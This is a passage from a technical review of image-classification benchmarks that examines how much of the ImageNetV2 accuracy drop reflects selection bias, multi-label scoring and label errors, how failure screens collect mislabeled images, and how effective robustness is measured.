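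new set = *n*/(*n* + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) × pool distribution

With ten workers and α = β = 2, the second share is 4/14, so 29% of the new set is distributed like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers the share would be 9%, and it stays above zero for any finite number of workers. The 29% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for ImageNetV2, because real selection frequencies do not follow these curves.

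Engstrom and colleagues then checked whether this had happened. They had 40 new workers judge every ImageNetV2 image and a subset of the original ones, mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images, which had been 2 points ahead in the first measurement, were now 4.5 points behind. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the team paid more and admitted only workers with good records. Since the workers could not tell the two sets apart, these changes should hardly affect the difference.

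The votes from 2018 contain the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' votes per image, and the average selection frequency of the chosen images was 2 to 3 points lower when measured with the remaining workers' votes. In another test, they matched with five workers instead of ten, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. The models and candidate images were the same, so noise in the matching alone can create several points of drop.

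### How much of the drop remains

To measure the effect on accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues asked how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. They gave more weight to images with frequencies that are too rare in the new set, and less to those that are too common. This splits the drop in two:

- The selection part is the accuracy on the reweighted set minus the accuracy on ImageNetV2 as published.
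- The remainder is the accuracy on the original set minus the accuracy on the reweighted set.

An invented example shows why the part of the drop caused by image selection is not a robustness gap. A model classifies 90% of easy images and 60% of hard ones correctly. Easy images make up 80% of the original set and 60% of the new one, so the model scores 84% on the original set and 78% on the new one. It loses 6 points even though it does equally well on comparable images from both sets.

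The researchers made three successive estimates of the remainder:

| Correction | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweight by the frequencies measured with 40 workers | 5.7 points |
| Also correct for the noise in those measurements, with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The first correction is still too small, because the votes of 40 workers are also noisy. The jackknife estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time and measuring how much the result changes. For the last estimate, the researchers fitted smooth curves to the true frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency, treating the votes as random draws. This estimate attributes 8.1 of the 11.7 points to selection.

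The reduction from 11.7 to 5.7 points is the most secure because it needs few assumptions beyond the new votes. The further reduction to 3.6 depends more on the statistical methods, although the two methods rest on different assumptions and agree within the margin of error. Two further biases probably make 3.6 too high. Some workers tick more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the model leaves out. The original images also had to satisfy both ImageNet's workers around 2010 and the later workers, whose standards may have differed, while the new images had to satisfy only the later workers.

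After the correction, models that are more accurate on the original set are still more accurate on ImageNetV2. Each extra point on the original set goes with 1.13 ± 0.05 extra points on ImageNetV2 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it. There is therefore no longer evidence that more accurate models have smaller drops, but the ranking of models hardly depends on how the builders of ImageNetV2 chose the images.

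A drop in accuracy is evidence of sensitivity to a distribution shift only if the two test sets are otherwise equally hard, and the remeasured frequencies suggest that they are not. Recht and colleagues could still reasonably object that the correction removes too much, because they had already attributed the drop to harder images and regard poor performance on slightly harder images as a weakness of the models. Someone whose users take cluttered or badly framed photographs would agree. Comparing models with people can show whether the new images are harder in general or only for models.

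### How trained people compare

Shankar and colleagues tested five people and 72 models on both sets. They labeled both sets by the same rules and counted any valid label as correct. All five people classified 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. They had practiced on other validation images but not on ImageNetV2, and they could consult a written guide and 100 training images per class.

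These are the published multi-label accuracies, with small discrepancies from rounding:

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

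All the models tested lost 5 to 8 points, while no person's accuracy differed by as much as 1 point between the old and new images. Even FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images, lost 5.9. High accuracy does not explain why the people's scores were stable, because person A was less accurate than FixRes on the old images and more accurate on the new ones.

The five people were co-authors of the paper, and three had helped write the answer key. To reduce their advantage, those three did not look at the images for six months. The other two had never seen the images and did equally well. Any advantage would raise scores on both sets, so it should have little effect on the drop. The small sample is a bigger limitation. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error is about 2 points for a person's drop and 2 to 3.5 points for a model's. People's accuracy may therefore also drop by a point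 or two, and FixRes's may drop by about 3.5 to 8 points.

The experiment is good evidence that people can classify ImageNetV2's images correctly and that much of the models' accuracy loss is avoidable, but it does not show that the two sets are equally hard. People mostly made mistakes about animals. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Such errors depend more on knowledge of breeds than on how clearly an image shows its subject. People also took as long as they needed, in one case 40 minutes, so a less recognizable image might have slowed them down without making them less accurate.

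The timing data give some support to this explanation. The median time was at most 60 seconds for 756 of the original images and 714 of the new ones, a slightly larger difference than chance would usually produce. On these faster images, the drop shrinks from 5.9 to 3.9 points for FixRes, from 5.3 to 3.6 for AdvProp and from 8.4 to 7.2 for ResNet-50. So part of the drop seems to come from images that people also find harder. The rest is too large for this to explain, at least for ResNet-50, where the margin of error is under 4 points.

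### When the two label sets follow different rules

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, tested 315 publicly available models trained on ImageNet, the 100 most accurate and 215 chosen at random. Under ordinary scoring, the models lost 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. Under multi-label accuracy, the difference was 0 to 11 points, and it was less than 1 point for 78 models. The paper reaches a more radical conclusion, that the models on average "perform equally well or even better on ImageNetV2". This goes too far even on the paper's own figures, because three quarters of the models still differ by at least a point.

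They also report a third measure, which tests whether a model ranks all the valid labels of an image at the top. The difference on this measure is only 0 to 6 points, but the measure is hard to interpret because they must have computed something other than the formula they print. That formula counts agreement over all 1,000 classes, so almost any model would score above 98%, but they report scores of around 70% on synthetic images.

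The main difficulty is that the two test sets were labelled using different protocols. For the original images, Anzaku and colleagues used ReaL, in which about half of the images could never get a second label because no rater saw them. For ImageNetV2, they used labels from an earlier project, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024). For that project, two annotators looked at every image with 20 suggested labels from EVA-02, a strong classifier. A more experienced annotator then revised the labels for the 6,425 images where the two disagreed or left out the original label. This annotator started with the earlier selections already ticked, which may have kept some doubtful labels in.

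By these labels, 16% of the original images and 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have several valid classes. Different annotation rules can easily produce such a gap, since the ReaL and ReImageNet shares differ by more than a factor of two on the same images. Shankar and colleagues used one protocol for both sets and found shares of 30.0% and 34.4% in samples of 1,000 images each. Anzaku and colleagues quote these figures and note that differences in protocol and sampling may explain why their own shares differ, but they still treat the higher share in ImageNetV2 as a main cause of the accuracy drop.

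The formula for images with several valid labels, *a*(1 − *m* + *mr*), shows how much depends on this choice. Take a model that names a valid class for 90% of the images in both sets, so that it has no robustness gap. Suppose that on images with several valid labels, it picks the designated one 60% of the time when its answer is valid. The 60% is only illustrative. The model's score under ordinary scoring is then:

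| Source of the shares | Images with several labels, old and new | Score on old images | Score on new images | Spurious drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two protocols | 16% and 48% | 84.2% | 72.7% | 11.5 points |
| One protocol | 30.0% and 34.4% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 1.6 points |

The first pair of shares would explain the whole published drop without any weakness in the models, and the second about a seventh of it. The second pair is much more credible, though imprecise. The 4.4-point difference has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the spurious drop could be anywhere from almost zero to 3 points. It is also unclear which of Recht and colleagues' three test sets Shankar's sample came from.

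The mismatch affects multi-label accuracy as well. If the labels for the old images leave out valid classes, models lose points for correct answers, while more generous labels on the new images give them credit for similar answers. This raises the new scores relative to the old ones and can hide a real gap. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. On the images that no ReaL rater saw, most classifiers probably give the original label anyway, so missing labels there may lower their scores only slightly. ReaL also excludes 6.3% of the old images for having no valid label, while the ImageNetV2 annotators found no valid label for only 1.3% of the new ones. The result for the 78 models is therefore not evidence that their robustness gap is close to zero.

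To correct a drop, an evaluator needs to relabel both test sets with the same annotators, instructions, rule for excluding images, and source of suggested labels. Ideally, the annotators see the two sets shuffled together, without knowing which set each image came from, as in the tests of Shankar and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues.

Breaking this rule can distort a drop in either direction. About 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong according to ReImageNet, and the estimated lower bound for ImageNetV2 is 4.4%. The first figure comes from relabeling every image and the second from the answers of two models, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the labels. If both figures were taken at face value, the formula for random errors would make the true gap of a 90% accurate model about 7 points larger than the measured drop.

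### What the studies add up to

The four studies answer different questions:

| Study | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | Do models do worse on new images collected in the same way? | Yes, by 10 to 14 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues | How much of the drop remains if workers recognize both sets equally often? | About 3.6 points |
| Shankar and colleagues | Do models lose more than trained people when any valid label counts? | Yes: 5 to 8 points, against less than 1 |
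| Anzaku and colleagues | How far apart are the scores under the existing multi-label annotations? | 0 to 11 points, under unequal labels |

The corrections overlap, so subtracting them all would count some points twice. Shankar and colleagues' multi-label scoring reduces the drop by roughly 3 to 6 points, more than the 1.6 points that the extra multi-label images would explain. A likely reason is that the designated object is less prominent in the new images. Workers would then select those images less often, and models would more often name another object. If a model picks the designated label 50% of the time on the new images and 60% on the old, the spurious drop in the one-protocol example grows from 1.6 to 4.7 points. Engstrom and colleagues would count many of the same images in their selection part.

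None of the four studies applies both corrections to the same predictions. Shankar and colleagues come closest, reporting that three models lost 3.6, 3.9 and 7.2 points under multi-label scoring on the images that people classified quickly. Engstrom and colleagues calculated their 3.6 points with single labels, so that figure may still include some valid answers marked wrong. For models of around 2020, the robustness gap on ImageNetV2 is therefore probably a few points, and less than half of the published drop. It is unlikely to be zero, since people lost very little accuracy on the same images.

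Recht and colleagues, who created ImageNetV2, do not appear to have replied directly to the criticism. All four worked on the comparison with people, which appeared in the same 2020 conference volume as *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, but neither paper cites the other. Three of them also worked with Taori and colleagues, who thank Engstrom for conversations but do not discuss the matching error in their main text. Taori and colleagues cite the stable human accuracy as evidence that scores on the two sets are comparable. This evidence addresses the concern that the new labels might be unusable, but not the finding that workers select the new images less often.

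The uncorrected drop is smaller for more accurate models, but it remains. In Taori and colleagues' best case, a model trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 expected from its ImageNet accuracy. In a paper last revised in May 2025, Anzaku and colleagues tested at least eight models that score above 88.8% on ImageNet, and all of these still lost roughly 6 points or more under ordinary scoring. These results don't show how the leading models of late 2025 and 2026 perform on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

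Ordinary scores are also a poor measure of the gap for models this accurate. If 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a model that scores above 88% must be matching some of the wrong labels, and it may lose that advantage on new images.

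## Are the examples that models fail hard or mislabeled?

ImageNetV2 was meant to be about as hard as ImageNet. Other benchmark builders want harder images, because strong models already do well on ordinary ones. They often use a failure screen, which keeps only the images whose labels chosen models fail to predict. The screen keeps hard images, such as those that show an object half hidden or from an odd angle, but it also keeps mislabeled images that the models classified correctly. Builders usually assume that the images it keeps are hard.

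### How a screen collects label errors

Guo measured this effect by running failure screens on ImageNet's validation images, for which ReImageNet and ReaL show which labels are wrong. The screens used 103 public classifiers as filters, and an image survived a screen if the chosen filters failed to give its original label. The quality of the survivors' labels follows from a simple relation:

error rate among survivors = overall error rate × share of mislabeled images that survive / share of all images that survive

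A screen therefore raises the error rate whenever mislabeled images survive more often than images in general. One of the strictest screens kept only the images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels got wrong. This left 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. According to ReImageNet, 61% of them are mislabeled, against 11.1% of all images. Solving the relation for the share of mislabeled images that survive gives

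61% × 3.8% / 11.1% ≈ 21%

The same calculation for correctly labeled images gives 39% × 3.8% / 88.9%, or 1.7%, so a mislabeled image is about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labeled one. The other 79% of mislabeled images dropped out because at least one of the 66 classifiers matched the wrong label, either by chance or because it had learned the annotators' mistake.

Many of the correctly labeled survivors aren't clearly hard either. A further 26% of the survivors show several labeled objects, so a model may have failed by naming a different one. Only 11% are correctly labeled images of a single class that no model recognizes, which is what a benchmark builder hopes to find.

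Under ReaL, even more of the images that remain after screening are mislabeled (69%). Both figures may be somewhat inflated, because annotators for both relabelings saw model suggestions and may have accepted some mistakes that the models share. This bias seems unlikely to explain most of the rise from 11% to 61%, but it would affect exactly the images that a strict screen selects.

Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the original label, a common way to search for label errors. When Guo took as many images from the bottom of this ranking as had survived the screen, 58% of them were mislabeled and 77% were also survivors of the screen. A strict failure screen therefore works much like a label-error detector, but benchmark builders keep the images it selects.

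### Can the error rate be predicted?

Guo varied how many models had to fail and how many differently cropped views each model got, in 482 screens. The fewer images survived, the more of them were mislabeled. When a single ResNet-50 had to fail, about a quarter of the images survived, and 28% of these were mislabeled. One curve fits all the screens except those that zoom in and out, with a mean error of 1.4 percentage points:

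error rate among survivors ≈ 1.3 × overall error rate × (share of images that survive)^−0.47

Each time the number of surviving images halves, their label error rate rises by a factor of about 1.4. With ImageNet's overall label error rate of 11.1%, the curve predicts that 43% of the survivors are mislabeled when 10% of images survive the screen, and 59% when 5% survive. It fits less well for the strictest screens. For the screen with all 66 classifiers, it predicts 68%, but the measured rate is 61%.

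The curve implies that selecting the images a model gets wrong works less well as models improve, because fewer images are left and a larger share of them are mislabeled. Mislabeled images account for 18% of the ImageNet mistakes made by AlexNet, a model from 2012, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

Guo tested the curve on 394 screens built from models not used to fit it: 22 zero-shot image-text models and 14 models pretrained on very large image collections. The mean error was 2.4 points for each group. A simpler rule, which assumes that a fixed share of mislabeled images survives each type of screen, was off by 6 to 7 points. These tests used the same ImageNet images as the fit, so they don't show that the curve works for other image collections.

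Guo then replayed the rules behind three published benchmarks on ImageNet's images and tried three screens on ImageNetV2. One of the benchmarks, ImageNet-D, consists of computer-generated pictures that four models fail. The predictions come from versions of the curve that Guo fitted separately to each type of screen, using ReaL's labels for the three ImageNetV2 screens:

| Screen | Images that survive | Mislabeled, predicted | Mislabeled, measured |
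|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNetV2, ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNetV2, at least 50 of 66 models fail | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNetV2, all 66 models fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

ImageNet-A's rule lets a model choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is a good explanation for the large miss on that rule. The restriction prevents many mistakes and so makes the screen look strict. With 200 classes, about 9% of the mislabeled images and 2% of the correctly labeled ones survive. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, 30% and 5% survived. Because the restriction removes both kinds of image at similar rates, the number of survivors falls sharply, but the share that is mislabeled hardly changes.

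On ImageNetV2, the curve underestimates the mislabeled share for the stricter screens. All 66 classifiers fail on about 41% of its mislabeled images, twice the share on ImageNet. One possible reason is that the classifiers learned the habits of ImageNet's annotators and so reproduce fewer of the label errors in ImageNetV2, which other workers labeled. But how far off the curve is depends on who checks the labels. The measured figures in the table come from human relabeling by Anzaku and colleagues. Two AI models that Guo used as judges rated 53% of the images in the strictest screen as mislabeled, slightly below the 58% that the curve predicts from their estimate of the overall error rate.

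On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best model in Guo's experiment misclassifies only 0.8% of the images, and the same share of test labels disagree with most human annotators. The strictest screens built from such accurate models left 13 to 36 images, and about half of these were mislabeled because the models rarely misclassify correctly labeled images. The curve was off by an average of 10.1 points across the CIFAR-10 screens.

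The relation is arithmetic and holds for any screen. The curve is useful as a warning before a benchmark's release, but a builder with a new pool of images needs to check a sample of the images left after screening. Guo had not released the code or the per-image data when the paper appeared in November 2026, so others could not yet rerun the analysis.

### Why ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A turned out differently

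Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, applied their screen of 324 CLIP crops to seven ImageNet-style test sets, which left 13,925 images. They then tried to clean up the labels:

- They removed 295 images that were obviously unusable, such as an entirely black picture labeled "great white shark".
- The first author looked through the rest and flagged 3,133 as doubtful. Groups of students voted on these, and 2,280 images went.
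- They dropped another 370 images from overlapping classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

This left 10,980 images, and Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong. Guo's audit puts the share at about 36%. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and of the 5,464 of these with a clear ReImageNet annotation, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. The 36% estimate combines this result with one annotator's judgments on a sample from the other sources. Correcting the labels also changes how robust zero-shot image-text models appear on the benchmark.

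The cleaning probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. When Guo ran the CLIP screen on ImageNet's original validation images and accepted the same answers as the benchmark, 56.5% of the images that survived were mislabeled, compared with 32% in the finished benchmark. But the two sets of images differ. Only about 600 images survived Guo's run, whereas Guo matched 5,646 of the benchmark's images to ImageNet originals, classing 4,551 as unchanged copies and 1,095 as artificially corrupted. No accepted answer is correct for 33.5% of the unchanged copies and 28.1% of the corrupted ones, so the corrupted images lower the overall rate only slightly.

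Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues took more precautions when they built ImageNet-A for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They picked 200 classes that are hard to confuse, avoiding overlapping groups such as "eraser", "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case". Many of the animal photos came from iNaturalist, a website where users identify wildlife. Two ResNet-50 models then classified ten crops of each image. The researchers deleted an image if either model got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They also kept at most 15 images of each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx. Finally, graduate students who had memorized the classes picked out clear images that showed only one class.

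For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 images. Of these, 8,925 passed the screen, 1,452 remained after the cap on repeated confusions, and the students chose 80. An image entered ImageNet-A only if a person picked it, whereas most images stayed in ImageNet-Hard unless one person had found them doubtful. This is probably the most important difference between the two datasets, because a reviewer who picks 80 images out of 1,452 can skip every doubtful one.

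In Guo's audit, one volunteer judged 200 images from ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140 and found 10% of those mislabeled, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. ImageNet's own error rate is 6.5% on the same 200 classes, which is the fairer comparison, and 11.1% overall. The interval includes 6.5%, but it also includes rates more than twice as high. Across all 200 images, the error rate would be 7% if the 60 undecided ones were all correctly labeled and 37% if they were all mislabeled. ImageNet-A therefore has better labels than ImageNet-Hard, but the audit is too small to show that ImageNet-A's screen added no errors.

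AdVQA also suggests that human checks after a screen reduce disagreement about the answers. Its questions about images were written to fool models, and its builders had other people confirm that each question was answerable. For 10.5% of the questions, no answer had the support of at least half of the ten annotators. Guo found that the same was true of 19.2% of questions in VQA v2, an ordinary set without a failure screen. The two sets also differ in their images and in how people wrote the questions, so the checks may not be the only reason for the lower rate in AdVQA.

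Correct labels don't guarantee that a benchmark tests the intended ability. Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from almost zero to 14.6% by enlarging the images and cropping to the center. Models fail on some of the images because the object is small, so a model can score higher by zooming in, without getting better at recognizing unusual objects.

### Do correctly labeled survivors stay hard?

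Guo took the images that many of the 66 classifiers get wrong and kept only those that ReImageNet and ReaL both confirm as showing the labeled class and no other. The 36 models that had played no part in the screen then classified the images before and after this check:

| Classifiers that must fail | Images | Mislabeled | Accuracy | Confirmed images | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
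| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38% | 28% | 694 | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% | 22% | 444 | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% | 7% | 41 | 25% |

In the middle row, about half of the models' errors were on mislabeled images. Accuracy doubled to 44% on the images with confirmed labels, still far below these models' 79% average on the full validation set. The same procedure on ImageNetV2 gave similar results: accuracy was 23% before the label check and 45% after it, compared with 72% on all of its images. So models have trouble with some correctly labeled images, and the images that one group of models gets wrong are also harder for other models.

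Accuracy on the confirmed sets doesn't measure how large that weakness is in ordinary use, because it ranges from 25% to 50% depending on how many classifiers the builder required to fail. An accuracy drop on a benchmark screened this way therefore partly reflects how strict the screen was, even if every label is right. Such a benchmark is better suited to comparing models that the builder did not use for screening.

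### Estimates for test sets without a full relabeling

Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six test sets derived from ImageNet, using the answers that GPT-5.4 and the image-text model SigLIP2-g share. On ImageNet-A, the two models agree on 3,541 of 7,500 images, and their shared answer contradicts the label in 14.8% of these cases. On ImageNet images of the same classes, ReImageNet shows that only 2.57% of their shared answers are wrong. The estimate is the difference, (14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541, or 433 mislabeled images. The sixth set in the table, CounterAnimal, consists of animal photos that test whether models rely on the background:

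| Test set | Images | Shared answer contradicts the label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

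These estimates are lower bounds if the models' shared answers are wrong no more often on the shifted images than on ImageNet, because labels can also be wrong where the models disagree. The estimates for ImageNet-R and ObjectNet would fall to zero if shared mistakes were only 1.7 times as common on the shifted images as on ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, shared mistakes would need to be 5.8 times as common.

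Even the larger increase is possible. Suppose that two models have the same accuracy, err independently, and give the same answer in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, 0.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, 4.4% are wrong, about 14 times as many. The percentage rises because the models share more wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

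GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g probably do make more mistakes on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. They agree on only 47% of ImageNet-A images. On ImageNet images with one valid label, GPT-5.4 is 77.9% accurate and SigLIP2-g is 89.7% accurate, so they must agree on at least 67%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that agreement between models can fall along with their accuracy under a distribution shift, so the lower agreement on ImageNet-A suggests that at least one of them is less accurate there.

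ReImageNet allows a rough check of the estimate that ImageNet-R has 456 label errors, because its annotators marked which ImageNet images are renditions, such as toys and drawings. On the 410 renditions with one valid label, GPT-5.4's error rate is 1.1 times its usual rate and SigLIP2-g's is 1.4 times. If the two models' mistakes were independent, shared mistakes would be about 1.5 times as common on renditions as usual, which would reduce the estimate to little more than 100. ImageNet-R's renditions may well be harder than ImageNet's, which would reduce it further.

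Volkov and colleagues chose these two models because their mistakes on ImageNet had seemed uncorrelated. Research on language models suggests that such pairs are rare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models from different families hardly reduced their shared errors. Similarly, *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that methods for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabeled shifted data often overestimate it, especially when the model makes many errors.

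Guo's AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, provide a more direct test, though for the slightly different task of judging whether a given label is right. Guo counted an image as mislabeled only if both judges rejected its label. Measured against ReImageNet, the judges found 40% to 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the group of ImageNet images. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 that the human annotator had identified. Correcting their verdicts with the error rates measured on ImageNet gave an estimate of 0% to 3% mislabeled images in ImageNet-A, compared with the annotator's 10%. The judges' error rates on ImageNet did not carry over to this shifted test set, and here assuming that they did made the estimate too low.

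Two of the six lower bounds are consistent with human checks. The annotator's 10% for ImageNet-A is above Volkov and colleagues' bound of 5.8%, and human relabeling of ImageNetV2 finds 11.9% of its labels wrong, above the bound of 4.4%. ImageNetV2 does not seem to have more wrong labels than ImageNet, where the share is 11.1% according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop in models' accuracy on ImageNetV2. For ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, the estimates depend too much on the assumption to show that a meaningful number of labels are wrong.

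### How good are ObjectNet's labels?

ObjectNet's contributors were told which objects to photograph, which should prevent many of the label errors that arise when workers confirm search results. In the original ObjectNet evaluation, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) argued that part of this drop arose because ObjectNet's photos show cluttered rooms, while ImageNet models are trained to identify one main object.

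Borji drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 photos from the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and ran six models on only the boxed area. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Overall, accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores for whole photos, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own. The published scores were higher than Borji's possibly because they combined predictions from several altered versions of each photo. Even if the boxes added 30 points to the published scores, a drop of at least 15 points from ImageNet would remain.

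Cropping each image to a box around the labeled object keeps a model from losing a point for naming something else in the room, but it also makes the object larger and centers it. The 10 to 15 points therefore reflect both unfair labels and a real difficulty with small or off-center objects.

Borji also came across wrong labels, including a "pillow", a "skirt" and a "tray", but did not count them. Many other photos had correct labels but were hard even for people, who had to look closely or read the text on a package, and this complicates any audit of ObjectNet. Guo's annotator could decide on 32 ObjectNet photos and rejected the labels of 66% of them. However, these photos had all passed ImageNet-Hard's screen, and the annotator may have rejected some labels because the object was unrecognizable.

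Results for CLIP also limit how much of the drop could be due to wrong labels. Taesiri and colleagues report that CLIP and ResNet-50 both score between 75% and 76% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scores 66.3% and ResNet-50 scores 36.2%. So on at least 30% of ObjectNet's photos, ResNet-50 misses a label that CLIP predicts from the picture. ResNet-50 may have named another object that was present in some of these photos, but wrong labels are very unlikely to explain so many failures.

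## When is a robustness gain more than higher accuracy overall?

CLIP and ResNet-50 are easy to compare on ObjectNet because they score about the same on ImageNet, so CLIP's 30-point lead can't come from higher accuracy overall. Most published comparisons are harder to interpret because the new method also changes accuracy on the original test set. In those cases, neither a smaller accuracy drop nor a higher score on the shifted test set shows that the model is more robust to the shift.

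A model's accuracy can drop only slightly under a shift because it was low to begin with. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict the paths of road users for self-driving cars. Under one shift, error rose by 11% for a simple baseline that ignores the map and the other road users, and by 20% for Wayformer, a much stronger model. The baseline's error was still almost four times as large as Wayformer's.

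Models that do better on the original test set usually do better on the shifted one too, so a higher score on the shifted set may not mean that a model is more robust. PNASNet-large beats AlexNet by 28 points on ImageNetV2, but it already leads by 26 points on ImageNet.

### Measuring a gain against a fitted line

Taori and colleagues compare each model with standard models of the same original accuracy. They plot shifted against original accuracy for many models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method, and fit a line. Before fitting, they convert each accuracy *x* with the logit function, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a straight line can't run past those limits. The line and the measure based on it are

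logit(expected shifted accuracy) = *w* × logit(original accuracy) + *b*

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

A model with zero effective robustness can still have a large robustness gap. It does no better under the shift than a standard model with the same original accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, which is the change that a method makes to a model's accuracy under the shift.

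The published ImageNetV2 scores can serve as an example. A line through AlexNet and PNASNet-large has *w* = 0.908 and *b* = −0.479. It gives 66.5% for ResNet-152 and 61.8% for VGG-19, which actually scored 67.0% and 61.9%. Now take a model exactly on this line and three invented methods for improving it:

| | Original | Shifted | Expected shifted | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
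| No method | 76.0% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 0 | |
| Method A | 80.0% | 68.0% | 68.6% | −0.6 | +4.2 |
| Method B | 70.0% | 60.0% | 57.2% | +2.8 | −3.8 |
| Method C | 76.0% | 67.0% | 63.8% | +3.2 | +3.2 |

Method A produces a better classifier but no extra robustness. Method B shrinks the accuracy drop from 12.2 to 10 points but makes more errors on both test sets. Only method C has positive values on both measures, as Taori and colleagues require of a useful method.

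Making a model worse can even raise its effective robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried over a hundred variations of the text prompts that describe the classes to CLIP. Some raised its effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Suppose a model on the example line, with scores of 80.0% and 68.6%, guesses at random on half the images. Its scores fall to about 40.0% and 34.3%. For an original accuracy of 40.0%, the line predicts only 30.0%, so guessing has added 4.3 points of effective robustness.

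*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines effective robustness differently, as shifted accuracy divided by original accuracy. Random guessing leaves this ratio almost unchanged, at 0.86 in the example, but the ratio tends to rise with accuracy even among models on the line, from 0.78 for AlexNet to 0.87 for PNASNet-large. The two definitions can also rank models in opposite orders. A model with 90% original accuracy and 80% shifted accuracy has a slightly higher ratio than method C (0.89 against 0.88), but it lies 2 points below the line, while method C lies 3.2 points above it.

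This reversal occurred in Ponnock's data. Across 15 training runs of small image classifiers, the ratio rose steadily with training length (a correlation of 0.98), while the fitted-line measure tended to fall. Ponnock reports both results and warns that they conflict. The paper's main comparisons are between models with nearly equal original accuracy, which both definitions rank in the same order.

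### Few methods beat the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with an explicit robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. Some of the robustness methods distort the training images with noise or blur. Others use adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it.

On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two test sets of video frames, original accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. The line explained nearly all of the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on one of the video sets, and 83% on the other. Most robustness methods left models close to it. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on more data, and even they gained little:

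- 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000
- 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images
- 1.1 points for a network that used 300 million images collected by Google

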